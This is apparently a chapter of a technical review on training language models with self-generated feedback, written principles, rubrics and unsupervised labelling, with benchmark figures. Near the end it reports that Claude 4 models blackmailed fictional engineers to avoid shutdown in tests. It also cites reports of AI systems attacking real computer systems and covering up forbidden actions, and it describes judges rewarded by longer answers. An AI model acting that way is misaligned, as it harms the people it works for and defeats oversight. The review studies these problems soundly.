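| Seed answers only | not reported | not reported | 65.1 |
| Round 1: seed answers and grading examples | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| Round 2: 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| Round 3: 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

At the time, 20.44% was higher than the scores of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, both long since overtaken. It also beat Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, which scored 13.87% after training on more than a million human annotations. But the answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

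The model became a better judge too, although neither self-graded round contained any new examples of grading. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" suggests that grading is a kind of instruction following, so it improved as the model got better at following instructions. But the 1,630 grading examples from human data raised agreement with people by 13.6 points, far more than the 3.0 points that the two self-graded rounds added in total. The test rankings came from Open Assistant, as did the grading examples, so they don't show how well the model would judge in another domain.

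Without the grading examples, the model gave most responses a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next, and the loop nearly stalled. The rubric's wording also mattered, but finding that out required comparing the model's judgements with human rankings. The model fine-tuned on seed answers agreed with those rankings 65.1% of the time when the rubric added up points, but only 26.6% of the time with an earlier rubric that described five levels of quality.

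To save time, the researchers used a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, to write all the new prompts, though they checked that the model in training could write prompts too. They also used Claude 2 to compare successive versions of the model during training so they could decide when to stop.

Results outside chat were less encouraging. Accuracy fell between the first round and the third, from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 35.48% to 31.86% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues expected little change on these tasks because the Open Assistant prompts have little to do with them.

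### Training the judge as well

The original loop trains the model to answer but not to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model grades its own gradings. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven responses to each prompt and grades each one eleven times. For the response whose scores vary most, the model then compares many pairs of gradings, choosing the one in each pair that follows the rubric more accurately. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of responses.

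They also added a rule against long answers. The shortest response with a score near the top becomes the preferred one, and the longest with a score near the bottom becomes the rejected one. In the soufflé example, the scores run from 1.67 to 4.67. The last round defined "near" as within 40% of the range, which would put both responses 1 and 4 near the top. The two-sentence answer is then preferred over the long list, which happens to contain the bad advice about the oven.

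After four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, had risen from 22.92% to 39.44%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length rule reached 35.49%, so training the judge accounts for about four of the 16.5 points gained. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the model scored 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

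The judge showed little sign of lasting improvement. It agreed with human rankings 62.81% of the time at the start, 66.64% after two rounds and 62.96% after four. The researchers suggest it had adapted to the model's own responses, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. They had also stopped training the judge after the second round. By then, when two gradings differed in score, the model chose the higher one 97.68% of the time, up from 63.04% a round earlier.

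### Using the reward inside the policy

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replace the grading prompt with the implicit reward of a DPO policy. They use this reward to rank sixteen responses to each prompt and then train on the best and worst. They call the method DICE. The score of a response is

β log[policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] − α × length of y in characters

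Without the second term, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore search for the value of α that minimizes the average difference in length. At α = 0.023, the preferred responses were on average 21 characters shorter.

Chen and colleagues also mix in preference pairs from the policy's original DPO training, so that the model doesn't drift too far on its own labels. Half of each round's pairs came from this older data. They call it human preference data, but it is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. DICE therefore combines self-generated feedback with feedback from a teacher model.

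Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr-7B from 12.69% to 20.71% and that of a Llama-3-8B model from 18.20% to 27.55%. Most of the gain came from the length penalty. In Zephyr's first round, the win rate was 13.32% with neither the old pairs nor the length penalty, 15.92% with only the old pairs, 18.88% with only the penalty and 19.03% with both. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to about 15% because the answers became too short. The gains stopped after three rounds.

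On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues had found the implicit reward weaker than an explicit one on unfamiliar datasets. The results are compatible if a policy is better at ranking the kind of text it writes itself, and DICE only needs it to rank its own responses.

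### Checking one judgement against another

A self-graded pair may contain two equally good responses, in which case the label is mostly noise. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, look for such cases by ranking the same responses twice, with the current model's implicit reward and with that of the model from the round before. They then soften the labels according to how far the two rankings agree:

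loss = c × (DPO loss for the pair) + (1 − c) × (DPO loss for the pair in reverse)

Here c is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Suppose the current model ranks the soufflé answers 4, 1, 2, 3 and the earlier model ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2. They agree on four of the six possible pairs, so c is 0.67 for this prompt. If the average over all prompts were also 0.67, training would push the predicted chance that response 4 beats response 3 towards 67%, whereas ordinary DPO would push it towards 100%.

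Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about seven billion parameters on 3,400 Open Assistant examples. They then gave the models unlabelled prompts, most of them questions about science, social situations and grade-school maths. The table shows average accuracy on new questions of the same kinds, scored against the correct answers.

| Training | Llama-2 (%) | Llama-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
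| Seed data only | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Two rounds of self-rewarding | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| Two rounds with CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| Two rounds with outside labels | 59.35 | 82.12 |

Ordinary self-rewarding badly hurt Llama-2, the weaker model. CREAM prevented this but raised accuracy by only about one point. Outside labels, which came from a separate reward model and the correct answers, raised it by ten points, so Llama-2 had much room to improve but couldn't produce the labels it needed. Llama-3 could, and it did slightly better with CREAM than with outside labels. But Llama-3 also deteriorated under ordinary self-rewarding. After three more rounds, its accuracy was 68.59%, compared with 82.73% under CREAM.

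It isn't entirely clear why CREAM works. In the first round on Llama-3, the average c was only 0.39. Wang and colleagues call this acceptable, but in their formula any value below 0.5 gives more weight to the reversed label. Accuracy still rose by a point and a half in that round. Part of the benefit may come from weaker training on unreliable labels. Two successive versions of one model can also share a mistake, and CREAM would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

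*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges within the same model, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. In ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. The prompted judge was probably the weaker of the two, because it was right only about 50% of the time on a standard test for reward models.

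Their method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the judges to agree. When one judge is at least 70% confident in a response, training moves the other towards the same choice. DPO then trains the model only on pairs where both judges agree. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%. Ordinary self-rewarding barely changed it (10.74%), but labels from a strong outside reward model raised it to 15.91%. The model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions and grade-school maths hardly changed.

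### Dropping the seed labels

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, use no seed data. In their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), the model receives a short description of a person, such as a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, and guesses what that person might ask. It then writes two responses and picks the better one based on relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. Training uses SimPO, a method similar to DPO that scores a response by its average log probability per token and needs no reference model.

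The descriptions come from Persona Hub, a large collection built automatically from web text. Using them cut the share of repeats among the model's prompts from 45.7% to 0.7% and raised the trained model's win rate by about ten points. Without them, several hundred of the 10,000 prompts asked for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*.

Training on 60,000 self-made examples with SAO raised the length-controlled win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.1% to 69.2%. The same model reached 72.4% when trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback prompts and outside labels. Self-generated data came close to outside labels for this model, but not for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rose from 22.9% to 33.3% with SAO and to 53.7% with outside labels. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got slightly worse with SAO.

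The difference seems to come mainly from the judging. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on 10,000 prompts with different combinations of writer and judge. When Llama-3-8B wrote the responses and Gemma judged them, Gemma's raw win rate rose from 39.30% to 72.73%, almost as high as when Gemma did both. When Gemma wrote the responses and Llama judged them, the win rate fell to 34.35%. A developer can therefore roughly predict whether self-training will work by first testing the model as a judge. In a new domain, that test requires some trusted labels.

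### The human input that remains

SAO needs no seed labels, but like Meta-Rewarding, it starts with a model that its developer had already trained extensively on preferences. The original experiment used a base model and needed several thousand human examples to begin.

| Method | Seed labels | Source of prompts | Judging instructions | Earlier preference training of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
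| Self-rewarding | 3,200 human answers; 1,630 gradings that match human rankings | Llama 2-Chat, following human examples | Five-point rubric | None |
| Meta-Rewarding | The same kind of grading examples | Llama 2-Chat, following human examples | The same rubric, plus instructions for comparing gradings | Yes |
| DICE | UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4, reused in each round | UltraFeedback | None in the loop | Yes, on UltraFeedback |
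| CREAM | 3,400 human examples | Open Assistant and five sets of test-style questions | None | Probably, judging by the models' starting scores |
| SCIR | Example answers from two public datasets; 2,000 grading examples | Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | Two judging prompts | None for Mistral-7B |
| SAO | None | The model itself, given Persona Hub descriptions | Four criteria | Yes |

The last column is the easiest to overlook and probably the most important for the newer methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it had already been trained on large amounts of human feedback before they started grading their own outputs. Whether that training carries over to a new domain depends on what the feedback covered, which developers rarely publish in detail.

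### What the win rates measure

All the headline results except CREAM's come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the model's answers and its own. A rise from 20% to 40% means that GPT-4 Turbo picks the model's answer twice as often as before. This is evidence of better answers only to the extent that GPT-4 Turbo's choices match people's.

Self-rewarding can raise a model's win rate largely by making its answers longer. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the raw win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, a gain much like the one Yuan and colleagues originally reported. But the answers grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871, and the length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%. Yuan and colleagues reported only the raw win rate, so some of their improvement may also have come from longer answers.

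Adjusting for length doesn't remove a judge's other preferences, such as one for confident, well-organised lists. In an example from Yin and colleagues, someone asks for famous actors who started on Broadway. After SAO, Gemma lists 33 names instead of 10, but it wrongly says that Emma Stone and Scarlett Johansson made their mark on Broadway before succeeding in film. Both were film stars first. Before SAO, the model mentioned Johansson without making that mistake. A judge that rewards coverage and doesn't check dates would prefer the newer answer.

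Gemma's win rate after SAO also rose by 27 to 33 points when three other language models did the judging, so the gain isn't peculiar to GPT-4, though all of these judges may share the same preferences. Only the original study had people compare the answers. The only judges were three of its authors, who compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. Like GPT-4, they increasingly preferred answers from later rounds.

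Scores on tests with correct answers are harder to inflate. Gemma averaged 74.28% on six such tests before SAO and 74.41% after. It lost two points on grade-school maths but gained three on a separate set of harder problems. This suggests that SAO mostly changed how Gemma presents its answers and had little effect on how many it gets right.

CREAM provides the most direct evidence on new domains. Its seed data was general chat, and its new prompts were science, social and maths questions without answers. It then tested accuracy on the same kinds of questions. One model gained three points and the other gained one point. Because these questions have a single correct answer, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn a new community's preferences.

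The other studies come less close to testing self-training in a new domain. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on maths and factual questions, which their seed data largely lacked, but they didn't train it on such questions, and its accuracy fell. Meta-Rewarding raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 20.6% to 29.1%. The Arena-Hard queries were very different from Meta-Rewarding's training prompts, but the model had probably seen similar questions in its earlier training. DICE and SCIR drew their new training prompts from the same datasets as their starting data. SAO has no seed data to compare its prompts with, and Gemma's earlier training may have covered any of the topics that SAO's personas asked about.

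None of the six ran the experiment needed for the cooking assistant, which would start with human preferences about engineering answers, let the model grade its own answers to cooking questions, and then ask cooks whether the answers improved.

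## Can written principles and rubrics take the place of preference labels?

Written criteria can replace many preference labels when a capable model already recognises the qualities they describe. In one large comparison, people liked summaries and chat answers from models trained with written criteria about as much as those from models trained on human labels. In medicine, model-written criteria have worked about as well as physicians' criteria, though a stronger model did the grading. Researchers disagree more about whether principles taught in one setting still guide a model in another.

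### Why one sentence can do the work of many labels

A developer who wants safe cooking advice can collect thousands of pairs in which people picked the safer answer. The reward model must then learn what the preferred answers have in common. Alternatively, the developer can write one sentence, such as "Choose the answer a home cook could follow safely", and have a language model choose between the answers. This can work because the language model has already learned what "safely" means from its training text. But the sentence adds no knowledge of cooking, so a model that is wrong about when to open the oven would still pick the wrong answer.

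In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models choose between summaries and compared their choices with people's. When the prompt only asked which summary was better, the largest model agreed with people 76.1% of the time. Detailed rating instructions raised this to 77.4%. Model size mattered far more, with agreement of 78.0% for the largest model and 62.7% for the smallest.

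### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses sixteen written principles for choosing between responses in place of human labels of harmlessness. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The first stage produced example answers. It started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so the model often complied with harmful requests. For instance, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the same model to explain what was harmful about its response, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response, it advised against hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times for each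 of 182,831 prompts, following a randomly chosen instruction each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The second stage produces preference pairs. The fine-tuned model generates two responses, A and B, to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model receives both responses and one of the principles, and the probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, the reward model learns to predict a 70% chance that A is better. Strictly speaking, the policy doesn't grade itself, because a different model does the labelling. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

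In another version, the helpful model reasoned step by step before labelling. This led it to assign nearly all the probability to one option each time, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The researchers solved this by limiting the labeller's probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. The reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, 43% of its data. People had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the researchers wrote worked examples for the labelling model to follow. In the final evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between their responses.

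The crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the evaluation instructions favoured the new method. The researchers told crowdworkers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that evaded the question. The older policy was trained on labels from workers who had simply chosen the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion. Fresh human labels that followed the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, but collecting them takes much longer than rewriting a principle.

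### Comparing machine labels with human ones

Constitutional AI used human and machine labels together, so it couldn't show whether one was as good as the other. Lee and colleagues compared them directly. They had the largest PaLM 2 model label pairs of responses, then used its labels to train a policy that started from the smallest PaLM 2 model. The labeller saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour a response for its position. The researchers trained a second policy on human labels for the same kinds of pairs.

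People then ranked the outputs. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named in each row. "Baseline" is the policy before any training on preferences.

| Comparison | Summaries (%) | Helpful chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against baseline | 73 | 64 |
| Large model's labels against baseline | 71 | 63 |
| Large model's labels against human labels | 50 | 52 |
| Small model's labels against baseline | 68 | not reported |
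| Small model's direct scores against baseline | 74 | 66 |

On a third task, harmless chat, the model trained on machine labels gave responses that people rated harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. These results are more convincing than a win rate based on GPT-4's judgements because people rated the responses.

In the fourth row's test, the labeller and policy were the same size. The small labeller agreed with people far less often than the large one, yet the win rate fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of its errors were probably random, and a reward model trained on thousands of labels can average those out. The test wasn't quite self-training, because the labeller had general instruction training while the policy had learned to summarise Reddit posts.

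In the helpful chat test in the last row, however, the policy and the labeller started as exactly the same model. The labeller gave each response a score from 1 to 10, calculated as

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(7), for example, is the probability it gives to the score 7. If it gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 7.1. The policy trained directly on these scores, and people preferred its answers to the original model's 66% of the time. The labeller had never had reinforcement learning, so this gain didn't depend on an earlier round of RLHF, as many of the self-rewarding results did. It is good evidence for self-generated feedback in ordinary conversation.

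The method did less well on Stanford Human Preferences, the source of the cooking questions. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, neither human nor machine labels meaningfully improved on the baseline.

### A critic stronger than the teacher

The summarising baseline was easy to improve on. It had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the machine-labelled policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. When the training examples are this weak, almost any guidance from a better model might help.

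Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, investigated this problem in chat. Developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, the stronger of the two. The researchers used about 46,000 prompts to compare three ways of training the same base models:

1. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
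2. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then use DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest.
3. Imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The second method usually beat the first, often by more than ten points in win rate, but the third matched or beat the second for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4. The test should have favoured preference training, because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the results, using the same prompt.

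A small simulation suggests why. It ranks a hundred possible answers by quality, with the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers can make the better ones more likely, but the student rarely writes anything as good as the teacher's typical answer. It can reach that level directly by imitating the teacher. A model that judges only its own answers faces the same limit, however good its judgement is.

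Despite this result, Lee and colleagues' finding that human and machine labels performed equally well still holds, because both policies started from the same weak baseline. But a gain over such a baseline is poor evidence that preferences were the best use of the stronger model. Imitation also requires a model that can already write good answers in the new domain. Without one, a developer has to improve on what the policy can produce.

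A stronger critic isn't necessarily more useful, either. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied models that revise their writing after reading another model's critique, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. A judge rated larger critics' advice more highly, but the same writing model didn't reliably follow it better or improve much more. A critic with eight billion parameters, trained to give advice that a particular writing model could use, outperformed a critic with 120 billion that lacked this training.

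### Turning a rubric into a reward

"Less harmful" covers one broad quality, but a medical answer can be polite and well organised and still give the wrong dose. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a later use of the judging methods that developers first built for preference labels. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the most detailed rubrics atomic, meaning that each criterion is a yes-or-no check. The criteria can come from the task, earlier mistakes or professional sources such as legal statutes.

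Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for every question. The reward for a response is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights)

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The dataset's reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved substances) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq, notes how severe the acidosis is and recommends the full amount. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the caution but shows no calculation.

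| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

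Response A is dangerous by the reference answer's standard, but it still scores 0.43 because its arithmetic is correct. Under GRPO, the effect of that score depends on the policy's other attempts at the question. If the only other attempt were response B, training would make response A less likely. But training would make response A more likely if the other attempt only noted the severity and scored 0.1.

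Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and choose a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. The importance labels didn't seem to help much, since a policy trained without them scored 38.8% on medical questions, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them.

Medicine needed more written guidance than harmlessness, which a constitution of a few sentences was enough to describe. GPT-4o wrote about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 medical questions, and these specific rubrics did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct.

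A model that writes rubrics can also turn a mistake in the question into a grading requirement. One chemistry question is about how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric made explaining "immulcifiers" an important criterion, so a response that pointed out the error could lose credit.

### Physicians' rubrics and model-written ones

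HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, comes with physician-written criteria, so researchers can compare those with rubrics written by a model. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on part of HealthBench, then tested it on 1,000 other conversations and scored its answers by how well they met the physicians' criteria.

| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
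| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Model-written rubrics scored slightly higher than physicians' rubrics, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Without one, the score was about four points lower. Even so, using a rubric raised the score by eight points compared with asking the judge for a number.

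The model that wrote the rubrics didn't have to be especially strong. Rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 31.9% when a Qwen model the same size as the policy did. But GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers during training, so most of the feedback still came from a teacher.

One of the tests also used rubrics, which may have favored the policies trained with them. But on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method still did about 7% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's score alone. This suggests that the rubric-trained policies learned more than how to satisfy a checklist.

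Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, removed the reference answers as well. An earlier method, *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), had a model write its own answer first and use it to criticise other answers, following a single principle, "best for humanity". Compute as Teacher combines several answers and turns the result into a rubric:

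1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model merges them into one answer.
3. The same copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the merged answer.
4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against each criterion, and the share it meets becomes its reward.
5. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards.

For a question about mildly high blood pressure, the criteria might include suggesting diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a doctor and avoiding a firm diagnosis. An answer that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8.

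The researchers trained three models on HealthBench conversations and tested them on 500 others. GPT-4o scored the answers, again using physicians' criteria. The margin of error is about one point either way. For the last column, a judge decided whether each answer was equivalent to the merged one.

| Model | Before training (%) | Physicians' rubrics (%) | Self-written rubrics (%) | Match with merged answer (%) |
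|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 40 | 38 | 18 |

Self-written rubrics did better than physicians' rubrics on Gemma, equally well on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama. The Gemma result is surprising because the test also used physicians' criteria. Perhaps criteria drawn from a model's own answers are closer to what it can achieve, and so distinguish better between its attempts.

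The merged answer also helped. When Llama based its rubrics on the question alone, the trained policy scored 34% instead of 38%. But a rubric based on a model's answers can also reward details the model made up. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a hospital admission note about a stroke patient who takes warfarin and has high cholesterol. Qwen's criteria require the note to list a statin and to state that the patient has had no chest pain or recent travel, none of which the user mentioned. A note limited to what the user said would score lower than one with made-up medical facts, and the averages in the table wouldn't show this.

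GPT-4o is still the teacher in this process, but it only has to answer narrow questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B replaced it, so the policy, the rubric writer and the judge were all the same kind of model. The trained policy scored 48%, compared with 54% when a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the judge. These scores came from a different evaluator, so they aren't comparable with the 38% in the table. Without the untrained model's score from the same evaluator, it is hard to tell how much of the 48% came from training.

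### Do principles hold in a new setting?

HealthBench training and testing both used health conversations. Principles would be more valuable if a model could learn them from one kind of task and apply them to another.

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a goal to pursue. In effect, chat was the source domain and acting through tools was the target domain.

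Researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the unethical option in three fictional dilemmas. The rate was 22% before this training.

| Additional training data | Tokens (millions) | Unethical choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 29 | About 3 |
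| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 | About 1 |
| Claude advises users who face dilemmas | 3 | About 1 |

The last row matters most for generalisation because in the advice data Claude only discusses a person's dilemma, yet the training changed what Claude did when it had to act. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data by drafting responses and then rewriting them to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%. The model therefore improved by revising its own responses towards a standard that people had written.

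The advice data also led to the best results on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced unethical choices in the test, but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. When the researchers selected training examples using scores from Anthropic's ordinary preference model, the results were worse than when they used a prompted judge. They suspect the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

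In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI had less success with a similar method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs before its final training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

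Later experience at Anthropic also gives reason for caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This general assessment isn't a controlled experiment, but it draws on newer models and real incidents. Kutasov and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that explaining principles can work better than giving examples of good behaviour, but they don't establish that a model will follow those principles in every new setting, so developers still need to test it there.

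### The choices people still make

With automatic labelling, people write instructions for judging answers instead of judging each answer themselves. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. When the trained model became too harsh or preachy, they rewrote some of the principles to discourage this. They were still giving human feedback, but by editing rules instead of labelling pairs. They also thought a wider group should help write future principles, which raises the separate question of who has the authority to choose them.

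When a model writes the rubrics, people make fewer choices, but those choices are still important. Jayalath and colleagues told the rubric-writing model to make high scores very difficult to earn, and they penalised answers longer than 750 tokens. They also chose the model that wrote the criteria and the one that applied them. A developer using the method for cooking would have to decide whether that length limit suits recipes.

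These choices matter more than individual labels because each one affects many pairs. A crowdworker's mistake affects one label, but each principle in Constitutional AI guided about one comparison in sixteen, so a badly worded principle could have distorted more than 11,000 labels in the same direction.

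## Can a model label preferences without any human labels?

A model can label preferences without human labels if it has already learned the standard that people apply from its training text. On common tests, such labels have worked about as well as human ones. They fail when the standard is peculiar to one person or community, and they often fail when another feature of the data is more salient to the model. For the best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), people supply only unlabelled pairs, one sentence defining the label, and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other, with no principles or rubric.

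### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a base model. They turn each pair of responses into a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", for the model to label true or false. ICM then searches for a set of labels that fit together. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

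mutual predictability = sum over all claims of log P(this claim's label | all the other labelled claims)

To compute the second line, the model reads every labelled claim except one and gives a probability for the missing label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea. One example of a contradiction is labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α is normally 50.

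Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Cheating a program's tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating a program's tests.

Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 should be true, and exactly one of claims 3 and 4. The table compares four ways of labelling the claims. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity every label in a given row has the same probability.

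| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the sensible labelling, and it scores much higher than the other two consistent labellings. The second row is equally consistent, since it prefers the worse act both times. It scores lower only because the model's training text associates harm with lying and cheating.

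The last row wins, although it is absurd. A column of identical labels is easy to predict, and the penalty is small compared with an α of 50. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which is why two pairs cost four points.) Wen and colleagues had the same trouble in practice, because maximising the score still left many contradictions. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly during its search:

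1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random.
2. Pick a claim, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D) by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T).
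5. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

T starts at 10, so ICM initially has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points. By the thousandth step, the chance is about 2%. Accepting such changes early and being able to relabel old claims help the search recover from bad starting labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, they fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

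### How good the labels were

The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 labels from each source.

| Task | Human or correct labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | ICM's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Spotting false answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
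| Checking solutions to grade-school maths problems | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Only the Alpaca row concerns preferences. Its human training labels came from one person per pair, while its test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels therefore predicted a group's choices slightly better than labels from single annotators did. They might not have beaten human labels collected with more care, and the four people's votes were still needed to tell which labels were better.

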